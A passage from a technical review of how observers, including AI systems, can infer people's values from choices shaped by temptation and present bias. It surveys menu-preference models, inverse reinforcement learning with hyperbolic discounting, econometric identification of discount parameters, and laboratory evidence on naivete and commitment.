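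No published work appears to extend Milli's algorithms to people who make mistakes, or to work out which menu comparison would be most informative next. The closest work is *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020), which studies a person choosing between random pairs of options. The person may make mistakes, but must be more likely than not to choose the option they prefer. The observer does not need to know how often the person errs, or on which questions. The observer picks, from a given class of possible preferences, the one that conflicts with the fewest choices. Chambers and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the person's true preference as the number of questions grows, under certain conditions on the class of preferences and on how the observer draws the pairs.

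They apply the result to menus, but only for people who prefer one menu to another whenever every ordinary utility maximiser would. This excludes anyone with a preference for commitment. Their theorem also requires that the random pairs almost never include two options between which the person is indifferent. This condition fails with a short list of dishes, because the dieter is indifferent between the two menus in 6 of the 21 pairs. The general method might still work for Gul and Pesendorfer's preferences over menus of lotteries, where exact indifference should be rarer, but someone would have to prove that these preferences meet the other conditions.

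### Mistaken forecasts

Milli also assumes that people are sophisticated. The answers of a naive person would show no sign of temptation.

Some people accurately predict whether they will resist temptation. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, ran a laboratory experiment in which the temptation was to read a story. She asked participants to rank menus with and without access to the story, then used a random mechanism to carry out their preferences, so some who had preferred to commit themselves faced the temptation anyway. According to their rankings, between a quarter and a third of participants expected to resist the story but preferred not to have to. Virtually all of them resisted when they had to choose.

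This result is also relevant to Dekel and Lipman's proof that menu rankings cannot show whether someone resists temptation with effort, or never resists but is unsure what will tempt them. If the person never resists, Milli's algorithm will still rank the menus correctly, but the order by u will predict their meals wrongly. Toussaert's participants behaved like people who resist. Observers can check whether the same holds for other people and other temptations by comparing the inferred order by u with what the person eats.

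### Temptations that add up

The algorithm infers the value of every larger menu from answers about menus of one or two dishes. This inference relies on set betweenness, the axiom under which only the most tempting dish on a menu does any harm. Dekel and colleagues' example of a dieter with two possible cravings shows that the axiom can fail, and the algorithm can miss the failure completely.

Suppose that the c values are 7 for salad, 3 for cake and 0 for chips. Resisting cake costs this dieter 1 and resisting chips costs 2, and if both are on the menu, the dieter pays both costs. The menus have these values:

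| Menu | True value | Value if only the strongest temptation counts |
|---|---|---|
| {salad} | 7 | 7 |
| {salad, cake} | 6 | 6 |
| {salad, chips} | 5 | 5 |
| {cake} | 3 | 3 |
| {cake, chips} | 1 | 2 |
| {chips} | 0 | 0 |
| {salad, cake, chips} | 4 | 5 |

In the first step, the dieter's answers about each pair match one of the six cases, and the observer concludes that the order by u is salad, cake, chips and the order by t is the reverse. The mistake comes in the second step, when the observer groups the full menu with {salad, chips} because both have salad at the top by u and chips at the top by t. The dieter prefers {salad, chips} to the full menu, since adding cake makes them worse off by another 1.

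The third step may not reveal the mistake. If the observer uses the smallest menu in each group, the dieter will rank all six of these menus exactly as Gul and Pesendorfer's formula predicts. A system that relied on this result would wrongly predict that adding cake to a menu that already had chips would not make the dieter worse off. It could repeat the mistake with each further temptation it added to the menu.

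A few extra questions would guard against this. The observer can pick some larger menus at random and ask the person to compare each one with the two-item menu that is supposed to be equally good. If the person clearly prefers one menu in a pair, the groups are wrong. The approximate algorithm has an advantage here because its questions already cover large menus. If temptations add up, there may be no set of weights consistent with all the answers, in which case the observer will know that the model does not fit.

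## Inferring values from a present-biased person's sequence of actions

Menu comparisons require people to answer questions in advance. Many systems have only a sequence of a person's actions, and must infer from it whether a lapse came from present bias or from weakly held values.

The person in the exercise example has a β of 0.5 and values exercise at −6 + 0.5 · 8 = −2 on the day, so they stay at home. Someone with no present bias who would gain only 4 from exercising values it at −6 + 4 = −2 and also stays at home. Without present bias, the first person would value exercise at −6 + 8 = +2, so a system that gets them to the gym helps them, while the second person is right to stay at home.

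Watching the two people for longer does not help tell them apart. If both follow the Boltzmann formula with a coefficient of 1, each exercises on 12% of days. If the effort falls from 6 to 3, both value exercise at +1 and go on 73% of days. An observer can infer only β times the benefit from their gym visits, and this product is 4 for both.

Their choices the evening before can distinguish them. Suppose the gym sells a day pass in advance at a price worth 0.25 units of utility. On another occasion, a friend offers to make the person go to the gym for a price worth 0.5.

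| Person | Offered a day pass | Offered the friend's help |
|---|---|---|
| Weak values | Doesn't buy it, stays at home | Declines, stays at home |
| Present bias, naive | Buys it, stays at home | Declines, stays at home |
| Present bias, sophisticated | Doesn't buy it, stays at home | Accepts, exercises |

An unused pass suggests naive present bias, and paying the friend suggests sophisticated present bias. But if the gym offers only passes, the sophisticated person behaves exactly like the person with weak values. How much we can infer from a sequence of actions therefore depends on which options the person had.

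### Working backwards from a route

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that makes this kind of inference about people walking to lunch. It models many possible walkers, who differ in how much they value each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how steeply they discount, and how often they act at random. Some don't discount at all, and the others are naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters.

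The program starts with a uniform prior over these combinations, within set limits. For each combination, it calculates how likely such a walker would be to take the observed route, then updates the prior by Bayes' rule. The result is a joint distribution, so the program can conclude, for example, that a walker is either naive and fond of the café or simply erratic.

In the main example, two identical doughnut shops and a vegetarian café are open. One shop is close to the starting point, and the other is slightly further away, on the shortest route to the café. Alice takes that route but turns into the second doughnut shop. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop.

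To see what these routes reveal, we can suppose, as a simplification, that a doughnut is worth 10 and that walkers divide the value of a meal n steps away by 1 + n. The first doughnut shop is 4 steps from the start and the second is 5. The café is 7 steps away by the short route and 8 by the detour.

If Alice values the café at 19, it is worth 19/8 ≈ 2.4 to her at the start, compared with 10/5 = 2 for the nearer doughnut shop. She is naive, so she sets off for the café. Four steps later, the second doughnut shop is one step away and the café is three. The doughnut is now worth 10/2 = 5 and the café 19/4 = 4.75, so she goes to the doughnut shop instead.

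Beth has the same preferences but foresees this. From the start, she values the doughnut at the end of the short route at only 10/6 = 1.7. The nearer shop is worth 2 to her and the café by the detour 19/9 = 2.1, so she takes the detour. Other values of the café lead to other routes:

| Value of the café | Naive walker | Sophisticated walker |
|---|---|---|
| Below 16 | Goes to the nearer doughnut shop | Goes to the nearer doughnut shop |
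| 16 to 18 | Sets off for the café, gives in | Goes to the nearer doughnut shop |
| 18 to 20 | Sets off for the café, gives in | Takes the detour to the café |
| Above 20 | Walks past the shop to the café | Walks past the shop to the café |

Someone who did not discount would take neither Alice's route nor Beth's. If they preferred doughnuts, they would go to the nearer shop, and if they preferred the café, they would take the short route and eat there.

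Beth walks an extra step to take a route with only the café on it instead of one with both the café and a doughnut shop. This detour is like a choice between menus, so an observer can learn about her menu preference from her route alone. Alice's route suggests that she is naive, since a sophisticated walker who expected to end up with a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop.

A single route cannot determine both how strongly Alice prefers the café and how steeply she discounts. With discounting half as steep (k = 0.5 instead of 1), she would give in if she valued the café at between 15 and 16.7. Her route therefore fits both a weaker preference for the café with mild discounting and a stronger preference with steep discounting.

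Evans and colleagues also gave the program three walks by one person, who ate at the doughnut chain twice and reached the café once by taking the detour. A program that ignores changes of mind infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as a random error. Their program gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, and this probability rose when the prior made random errors less likely.

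### Comparing the program with human judges

To find out whether these inferences were reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks.

In the first experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew which restaurants were open, and saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated several explanations from 1 to 3. Participants who saw Alice's route rated giving in to temptation highest, and those who saw Beth's rated avoiding temptation highest. The alternatives included a wish for variety and a liking for doughnuts or long walks. The earlier walks made this result more likely by showing participants what the walker preferred.

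The second experiment left out this information. Thirty-one participants explained Alice's route in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. For each route, the program's three most likely explanations matched the participants', and both ranked temptation below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. Alice may not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open, for example, or she may have liked the second one better. Temptation explains these routes only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, as it does in the table.

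In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three walks by one person, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. If each participant gave one answer, the usual formula for a 95% interval gives a margin of about 14 points.

The experiments test whether the program's inferences match people's judgements, which is a weaker test than whether they are correct. The walkers were imaginary, so there were no true preferences to check against, and the program's inferences and the judges' could contain the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

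### Resisting temptation along the way

Alice gives in and Beth stays away, but neither of them resists temptation at a cost. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, modelled people who do. In this model, a fast, automatic System 1 pulls towards immediate pleasure, while a slower System 2 makes plans and can overrule it with effort. If r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, the person takes the action a that maximises

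r₂(a) − ψ · (r₁(a*) − r₁(a)),

where a* is the action that System 1 likes best and ψ measures how hard it is to overrule. This is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, with r₂ as the commitment utility c and ψ · r₁ as the temptation utility t. Peysakhovich extends it to sequences of actions and lets System 1 discount the future more steeply than System 2.

In his example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the doughnut at 1 and the kale at 0, while System 2 values them at −1 and 1. If ψ is 3, resisting the doughnut reduces the kale's value to 1 − 3 = −2, so the dieter eats the doughnut, which is worth −1. Now suppose the dieter is choosing for tomorrow, and a day's delay multiplies rewards by 0.6 for System 1 and 0.99 for System 2. The kale is then worth 0.99 − 1.8 = −0.81 and the doughnut −0.99, so the dieter orders the kale.

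Peysakhovich then placed a doughnut and a kale smoothie on a grid and simulated people with a ψ of 5. Those who start far enough from the doughnut walk around it to reach the kale. If System 1 expects to get the doughnut eventually, each step away from the doughnut takes self-control, and people keep well clear of it. If System 1 expects System 2 to overrule it later, they pass one step from the doughnut.

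Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the wrong preferences for these people. In some of the simulated walks, the person started near the doughnut and ended up eating it. An observer who assumes the person is rational can only explain this by a positive reward for doughnuts. A system that relied on this inference would choose to give the person a doughnut rather than nothing, which would leave System 2 worse off.

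Peysakhovich's modified algorithm starts with a guess at both systems' rewards, computes how a person with those rewards would plan, and calculates how likely that person would be to take each observed step. It then searches for the rewards that make the whole set of walks most likely. Methods that improved the guess a little at a time got stuck on poor answers, so he used a slower method that explores many guesses at once.

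The algorithm correctly found that only System 1 liked doughnuts when it made the right assumption about whether System 1 foresees being overruled. If it wrongly assumed that System 1 foresees this, it still got the order of preferences right. It reached wrong conclusions when it assumed that System 1 doesn't foresee being overruled but System 1 did, and also when it assumed that the person was rational.

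This success may seem to conflict with Milli's proof that consumption choices reveal only the sum of c and t. But the two systems discount at different rates, so distance changes how much each of them counts. Suppose that the doughnut and the kale are equally far from the person:

| Steps away | System 2's part | System 1's part | Doughnut's total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | +5.00 | +3.00 |
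| 1 | −1.98 | +3.00 | +1.02 |
| 2 | −1.96 | +1.80 | −0.16 |
| 3 | −1.94 | +1.08 | −0.86 |

An observer who knows both discount rates can calculate the two parts from the totals at any two distances. If both systems discounted at the same rate, the two parts would shrink together and the observer could not separate them. Noor's method relies on a similar idea, that temptation fades faster with delay than considered preferences do. Peysakhovich gave the algorithm the true discount rates, which an observer of real people would not have.

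### Why the unbiased choice can remain unknown

Even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts and has unlimited data on their behaviour generally cannot work out what the person would do without present bias, as Skalse and Abate (2025) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

Skalse and Abate first ask what it means to act well when preferences change over time. In their example, before discounting, joining a gym is worth −1, exercising a day later is worth −16, and the benefit the day after that is worth 30. With the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 at the start, but when the day to exercise arrives, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. They compare three policies, or rules for choosing actions. A naive person joins and then goes home without exercising,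 while a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. A resolute person keeps to the plan that was best at the start, so they join and exercise.

Naive, sophisticated and resolute people all act the same way under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to each policy and ask which reward functions would produce the same behaviour. They find that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated people reveals only how much better one action is than another in each situation, as the person sees it at that moment. They leave the exact answer for resolute people open, because resolute people may act differently in the same situation depending on when they reach it.

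The exercise example shows why this is a problem. An observer knows that β is 0.5 and has worked out from gym visits that exercise is worth −2 to the person on the day. Many combinations of cost and benefit fit:

| Cost today | Benefit tomorrow | Value on the day (β = 0.5) | Value without present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | −2 | +2 |
| 10 | 16 | −2 | +6 |

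Each time we add 2 to the benefit and 1 to the cost, the person behaves the same, but exercise becomes better for them by 1. An observer could use any row to predict behaviour, but would need to know which row is correct to help the person do what they would do without present bias.

Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity arises in almost any environment where actions affect what happens next, provided that the weight the person gives to tomorrow relative to today differs from the weight in the policy that the observer wants to compute. Here the weights are 0.5 and 1. For any true reward function, another reward function then produces the same behaviour but a different best policy without the bias. The proof covers environments in which every course of action ends after a limited number of steps.

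Evans and colleagues could still learn something from a single route because they restricted what the walker might value. Skalse and Abate allow any action to have any reward in any situation, so they could explain Beth's detour by saying she likes that street. Evans and colleagues assume that utility comes from the restaurants, and in the main example they also assume that the two doughnut shops are equally good. When they dropped this last assumption in their second experiment, a preference for the second shop became one of the leading explanations of Alice's route.

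The environment also has to include choices that can reveal the walker's values. If the detour hadn't been available, Beth might have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, as someone who prefers doughnuts would.

Treating the unused gym pass as evidence that someone planned to exercise requires the same kind of assumption, because some people may simply enjoy owning passes. Committing a day ahead to exercise would reveal more, because β would then shrink the cost and the benefit equally and the observer wouldn't need to know its value. The observer would still have to assume that committing to exercise doesn't change how pleasant it is.

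### When the observer knows the bias

A bias that the observer understands can make behaviour more informative. If a walker who does not discount takes the short route to the café, the observer learns only that they value it above 10, the value of a doughnut. If the observer knows Beth's discounting and her type, her detour shows that she values the café at between 18 and 20.

*Human irrationality* reports the same effect in simulations of eight types of error and bias, including hyperbolic discounting, in 20 small random environments. Given enough data, seven of the eight made behaviour more informative, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. In a separate driving simulation, an observer had to tell which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead acted much the same whatever their reward, so the observer learned almost nothing. When drivers planned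 only three steps ahead, their behaviour varied more with their reward, and the observer learned about half of what there was to learn.

An observer gains this advantage only with a good model of the bias. Observers who wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior beliefs. But the model did not have to be exact, since assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Although each simulated person had only one bias, this result is encouraging for work on present bias, because researchers know more about its general form than about any one person's β.

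### Learning the bias from data

An observer could try to learn a person's bias instead of assuming a particular one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people turn rewards into plans. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't learn this without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They then tried two versions, each with an additional assumption. In the first, the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks, learns from those tasks how the person plans, and uses this to infer the rewards in other tasks. In the second, the observer assumes that the person is close to optimal, starts with a network trained on optimal behaviour, and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

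The simulated people moved around small mazes in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan collected. The table compares the version with some known rewards to three methods that assume a fixed model of the person. "Noisy" people choose with Boltzmann noise.

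| Simulated person | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Network, learns the bias | Exact planner, assumes near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 96% |
| Sophisticated | 88% | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Noisy naive | 53% | 77% | 99% | 48% |
| Noisy sophisticated | 52% | 75% | 99% | 48% |
| Average of 12 types | 67% | 80% | 90% | 72% |

Among the neural networks, learning the bias gave the best results for all four kinds of hyperbolic discounter. But for the two kinds without noise, an exact planner that ignored the bias did better. Neural networks only approximate planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. When the simulated people were optimal, the exact planner scored 98%, and both learning methods scored about 87%.

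Methods that ignore the bias may score well partly because the test is easy. Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer can do well in these mazes by finding the best square, which a person reveals by eventually reaching it. The values of a person who keeps giving in to temptation would be harder to infer.

The second version needed the assumption that people are close to optimal. It scored about 85% on average with that assumption, but scores fell to around zero when Shah and colleagues started from an untrained network instead. Yet one of these failed versions was the best at predicting behaviour, correctly predicting 72% of an optimal person's actions in new mazes, compared with 60% to 64% for the other networks. An engineer who chose the method with the best predictions would have picked one that learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

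People also probably don't plan in the same way throughout a task. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns a single reward function and several policies that look different distances ahead. It then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

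| Method | Actions predicted, crossing | Actions predicted, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 55% | 63% |
| Foresight fixed within each attempt | 62% | 68% |
| Foresight varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Copying actions without learning rewards | 69% | 79% |

Letting foresight vary with the situation improved the predictions, which suggests that a single fixed number may describe a person's planning poorly. However, the study measured how far ahead people seemed to look, not present bias. Nobody knows the participants' true values, so the study could not check the rewards it inferred. The method that predicted best did not infer any values. The new method's rewards also resembled the standard method's almost as closely as repeated runs of either method resembled each other. Modelling foresight may therefore have improved the predictions without changing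 much about what the participants seemed to want.

### Separating β from values

Economists have studied the same problem using dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who repeatedly choose between a few actions with some random variation. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend a result by Magnac and Thesmar to sophisticated people with present bias. If an observer sets the utility of one action to zero, then for any assumed values of β and δ, exactly one set of utilities reproduces the person's behaviour. The observer therefore cannot rule out a guess about β from the data alone.

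To learn more, economists use *exclusion restrictions*. These are assumptions that something changes the future consequences of an action without changing its immediate utility. Suppose that on some days, chosen at random, the gym promises a treat worth 2 units to anyone who exercises, and hands it over the next day. The effort today is the same with or without the treat. The table shows how often the two people from the beginning of this section would exercise:

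| Treat | Present bias (β = 0.5, benefit 8) | Weak values (β = 1, benefit 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% |
| Next day | 27% | 50% |
| Immediately | 50% | 50% |

An immediate treat has the same effect on the value of exercise for both people, and the observer can use that effect to infer how much they value the treat. Delaying the treat by a day halves the effect for the person with present bias but doesn't change it for the other person.

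This still does not show that the first person has present bias. Someone with a β of 1 and a δ of 0.5 would also give half weight to tomorrow, because the experiment measures only the product βδ. The observer also needs to test a treat that arrives two days later, which has weight βδ². For the person with present bias, that weight is still 0.5, but for the steadily impatient person it is 0.25.

Abbring and colleagues give a similar example with three periods. In the second period, the only future consequences are in the third, so choices reveal βδ. Choices in the first period also depend on consequences two periods ahead, which lets the observer separate β from δ. With more periods, the equations become more complicated because a sophisticated person takes their own later lapses into account. Two exclusion restrictions may then leave several pairs of β and δ that fit, though usually a finite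 number. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, had already found that one exclusion restriction may leave more than one possible discount factor even for people without present bias.

Identification also assumes unlimited data. Abbring and colleagues found that, with realistic amounts, they could estimate the product βδ precisely but β and δ separately only poorly, because a higher β can largely offset the effect of a lower δ on behaviour. Even in the simple example with treats, where β equals the square of the one-day weight divided by the two-day weight, independent errors of about 10% in the estimated weights produce an error of about 22% in β. This matters for a system designed to correct present bias but respect ordinary impatience, because it has to tell the two apart.

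Exclusion restrictions can also be hard to justify. If looking forward to the gym's treat makes the session more enjoyable, then the treat changes today's utility too, and the estimate of β will be wrong.

The timing of choices also provides evidence when a series of decisions has a known end. In the last period, people have no future to consider, so their choices directly reveal immediate utility. Before then, they have less future to consider as the end approaches, so if their tastes stay the same, changes in their behaviour show how they weigh the future. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) proves that, when there is such an end point, changes in choices over time can identify a sophisticated person's β, δ and utilities. But many habits, such as eating and exercising, have no obvious last period.

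Naive and partially naive people are harder to study, because the observer must also learn β̂, the present bias they expect to have later. Fang and Wang used exclusion restrictions to study women's decisions about mammograms, and claimed to have proved that such data identify β, β̂ and δ. Abbring and Daljord later showed that the main claim does not establish whether the model is identified, and that its proof is incorrect and incomplete. The model may still be identified, and Mahajan and colleagues proved identification for partially naive people in a three-period model with a particular set of restrictions. Abbring and colleagues' approach does not extend easily beyond sophisticated people.

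Abbring and colleagues trace the poor estimates of β to the evidence that exclusion restrictions provide: people's responses to future consequences, which capture preference reversals only indirectly. They suggest looking instead at whether people will restrict their own future choices when they gain nothing immediate by doing so. To their knowledge, no one had yet formally used such decisions to identify a dynamic discrete choice model.

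## What people's commitment choices show in practice

An offer to restrict someone's later choices reveals temptation only if the person expects to be tempted. In the exercise example, going to the gym costs 6 units today and brings 8 tomorrow, and most of the people below have a β of 0.5. The day before, they value three menus as follows:

| Person | {exercise} | {exercise, rest} | {rest} | Given the choice, they |
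|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | +2 | +2 | 0 | exercise |
| Naive | +1 | +1 | 0 | rest |
| Partially naive (β̂ = 0.9) | +1 | +1 | 0 | rest |
| Sophisticated | +1 | 0 | 0 | rest |

The naive person is indifferent between {exercise} and {exercise, rest} because they are sure they will exercise. Someone with no present bias ranks the menus the same way, so Milli's algorithm would classify both people as untempted by rest. Asking about more menus would not distinguish them, because a naive person answers every such question as if they had no present bias.

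Only the last column identifies the naive person. In Milli's model, someone who rests when they have the choice never strictly prefers {exercise, rest} to {rest}, because the option of exercising is worth nothing to them. The naive person rests but still strictly prefers {exercise, rest}. Their menu choices and gym visits each look normal alone, but no one who foresaw their own behaviour would produce both.

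### Comparing a menu with what the person takes from it

*Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Ahn, Iijima and colleagues, 2019) uses this mismatch to define naivete. An observer records how a person ranks menus and what they later choose from one of them, then compares how the person ranked that menu and a menu containing only the chosen item. A sophisticated person is indifferent between the two because they knew what they would choose. A naive person prefers the larger menu because they valued it for an item they didn't end up choosing. In the table, the naive person values {exercise, rest} at +1 but ends up resting, which they value at 0.

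If the person's choices vary, the observer compares the menu with a lottery. For someone who exercises on 27% of days, the lottery is a commitment that gives a 27% chance of having to exercise. The test does not require a particular utility formula, so the observer can use it without first estimating β.

However, the test fails when resisting temptation takes effort. The dieter who resists fish values {salad, fish} at 3 and then eats the salad, which is worth 4 on its own. They predicted their meal correctly, but the test doesn't count them as sophisticated because it requires them to value the menu and the salad equally. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, therefore check whether the person values having a better option available and whether they then choose it.

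Suppose that a dieter would rather commit to salad than to a burger. If they are sophisticated, they prefer a menu with both to a menu with only the burger exactly when they will choose the salad from the menu with both. If they are naive, they still expect to choose the salad whenever they will, but they may also expect to choose it when they won't, so all their mistakes are optimistic. One person is more naive than another if they make all of the other person's mistakes, and possibly more.

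Suppose our usual dieter expects the burger's t to be 2, when it is actually 4. They value {salad} at 4, {salad, burger} at 4 − 2 = 2 and {burger} at 1. Someone who resists burgers with effort would rank the menus the same way. But at the table, u + t is 5 for the burger and 4 for the salad, so the dieter eats the burger. An observer who saw only the ranking would conclude that this dieter doesn't need help with what they eat.

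Ahn and Sarver's group also show what naivete looks like in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Apart from rescaling, a naive person expects to choose whatever maximises

αc + (1 − α)u,

where α lies between 0 and 1, but at the table they maximise u. A sophisticated person has an α of 0. Someone who expects every temptation to be half as strong as it is has an α of ½, because c + t/2 = ½c + ½(c + t).

The formula excludes people who are wrong about the kind of temptation they will face, such as someone who prepares to resist sweets and then craves salty snacks. Ahn and colleagues also argue that no definition of naivete can deal satisfactorily with both random choice and self-control that takes effort. Dekel and Lipman's two dieters show why this is difficult. Suppose a dieter values {salad, fish} at 3, halfway between salad and fish, and then eats the fish half the time. The dieter is sophisticated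 if they expected this, but naive if they expected always to eat the salad and lose 1 in value from the effort of resisting the fish. The observer sees the same ranking and meals in both cases.

Le Yaouanq, who worked on the earlier definition of naivete, deals with random choice by using the version of Strotz's model in which people never use effort to resist temptation. In this version, a person knows what they want on reflection but is unsure what they will do. This makes naivete easier to define, but it requires assuming that the effort of resisting doesn't matter.

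### Doing without menu questions

Another approach is to ask people only what they would commit to, and then see what they choose from various menus. *Willpower and compromise effect* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, 2019) uses these two kinds of data to study people with a limited stock of willpower, w. Such a person can choose an option only if its temptation value, t, is within w of the highest t on the menu. Among these options, they choose the one with the highest commitment value, c.

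In one example, a customer collecting a rental car would, on reflection, prefer an economy car to a mid-size one, and a mid-size one to a luxury one. The cars' t values are 0, 2 and 4, respectively.

| Willpower | With all three cars available | With only economy and mid-size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Luxury | Mid-size |
| 3 | Mid-size | Economy |
| 5 | Economy | Economy |

With a willpower of 3, the customer can't turn down a luxury car for an economy one, because the difference in temptation is 4. They settle for the mid-size car. If the luxury car is unavailable, the difference between the mid-size and economy cars is only 2, so they take the economy car they wanted all along.

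An observer can check whether a customer's choice changes when an option they didn't take is removed. For an ordinary utility maximiser, it never does. For a customer who faces temptation, removing an option they liked better in advance than the one they took should make no difference, because they weren't able to take it anyway, but removing one they liked less in advance may change their choice.

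The method doesn't require people to forecast their own behaviour, so it works for naive people too but cannot show whether someone is naive. It also can't measure the effort of resisting, because the model treats resistance as effortless until the person's willpower runs out, and then as impossible. Customers who drive away in an economy car might have been happier without seeing the luxury one, but their choices won't show it.

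Masatlioglu and colleagues also work out what a monopolist would offer customers who don't know that their willpower is limited. The most profitable contract often has three options, including one that nobody takes, as both the firm and the customer expect. Its presence makes the cheap option harder to choose. Someone who signs such a contract has in effect picked a large menu, but this doesn't show that they wanted the extra options.

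### A laboratory test with both kinds of data

In Toussaert's experiment, some participants chose to avoid a tempting story and others had to resist it. The experiment is useful here because she recorded menu choices, forecasts and later behaviour for the same people.

An experiment in New York needed a temptation that its 120 participants couldn't satisfy outside the laboratory. Each participant wrote down an incredible or strange event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened it in front of everyone and looked surprised. Participants then had to spend 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments the computer asked for the latest number, and a correct answer earned $2. Anyone who read the story gave up the payment for one of these five answers.

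Participants ranked three menus: working without access to the story, working with the story guaranteed, and deciding during the task. They could also report ties. Half the time, the ranking had no effect and the participant decided during the task. Otherwise, the computer drew a menu at random, with better odds for higher-ranked menus, which gave participants a reason to rank honestly.

She then asked how much participants would pay (from 1 to 50 cents) or how many extra minutes they would work (from 1 to 10) to get a menu they had ranked higher. The last column of the table counts a preference as strict only if the person would pay or work extra for it.

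| Ranking | Likely meaning | From ranking alone | After offers to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| {work} ≻ {work, story} ≻ {story} | Expects to resist at a cost | 36% | 23% |
| {work} ≻ {work, story} ~ {story} | Expects to give in | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| {work} ~ {work, story} ≻ {story} | Untempted, or naive | 9% | 30% |
| {work, story} above both others | Wants to keep options open | 34% | 17% |
| {work} ≻ {story} ≻ {work, story} | Dislikes having to choose | 7% | 8% |

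There are 13 possible rankings, so people who answered at random would give each one 7.7% of the time. (The fourth row combines three rankings.) The ranking that sophisticated people with present bias should give was less common than that. Far more people seemed to want to avoid the effort of resisting than gave that ranking.

When Toussaert took offers to pay into account, the share of people who looked untempted rose from 9% to 30%. An observer would reach different conclusions about many of the same people depending on whether they considered those offers. This matters for Milli's algorithm, which relies on telling a weak preference from indifference.

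Some of those who seemed to expect to resist might have been unsure whether they would give in, so Toussaert asked participants to forecast their behaviour. Paying people for accurate forecasts of their own choices would give them a reason to make the forecasts come true, so she paid them for correctly guessing the choice of another participant who had ranked the menus in the same way. Only one of the 43 people who had ranked the menus like someone who resists with effort guessed that the other person would read the story. Their unpaid forecasts of their own behaviour were similar.

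Their behaviour matched. Of the 27 who had to decide during the task whether to read the story, one read it, compared with 15 of the other 60 participants who had to decide.

Other results showed signs of naivete. Of the 16 people who read the story, nearly half had expected not to. Three of the 28 people who looked untempted after the offers to pay went on to read it. Boredom or a careless answer could also explain this.

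Toussaert also tested whether resisting temptation made participants perform worse on the task. Of those who had no access to the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those who could decide during the task whether to read it. Participants' rankings affected which menu they got, so she adjusted for their preferences, which left a gap of 19 percentage points. The sample was too small to rule out chance with much confidence.

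The experiment suggests that people's foresight is fairly good, but it tested them under favourable conditions. Participants had just tried the task, the temptation would arrive within minutes, and most people could resist it. Forecasting how often you will go to the gym over the next year is harder. New members tend to overestimate how often they will go, and many people pay for memberships they hardly use.

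### Why people refuse commitments that would help them

Naive people see no reason to accept a commitment, but sophisticated people may refuse one too. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, says that sophisticated people will choose to bind themselves only if the cost of doing so and the uncertainty they face are both low enough.

Even a low price may be too high. In Laibson's example, a worker who puts in effort e pays an immediate cost of e²/2 and receives a benefit of e a day later. On the day, they maximise βe − e²/2, so they choose an effort of β. In advance, they would want an effort of 1. Leaving present bias aside, we can work out that committing to this would raise the value of the work from β − β²/2 to ½, a gain of

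(1 − β)²/2.

With a β of 0.5, the gain from commitment is a quarter of the work's maximum value. With a β of 0.89, the average for work in the Berkeley study by Augenblick and colleagues, it is only 1.2%. A worker with that β would be right to refuse a commitment that cost much more than 1% of the work's value, however well they understood themselves. The gain can be larger when a small bias changes an all-or-nothing decision, such as whether to go to the gym at all.

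This may partly explain why people rarely pay for commitments. Toussaert reports that in the same study, 59% of participants wanted to commit when it was free, and almost none did when it cost 25 cents. Those who accepted the free commitment were more likely to show present bias in their work, so their answers still carried some information.

Commitment also reduces flexibility. Suppose that the sophisticated person in the exercise example might fall ill, which would raise the cost of exercise from 6 to 20. Without a commitment, they never exercise. With one, they gain 8 − 6 = 2 when healthy and lose 20 − 8 = 12 when ill. If the chance of illness is p, the commitment is worth

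2(1 − p) − 12p = 2 − 14p,

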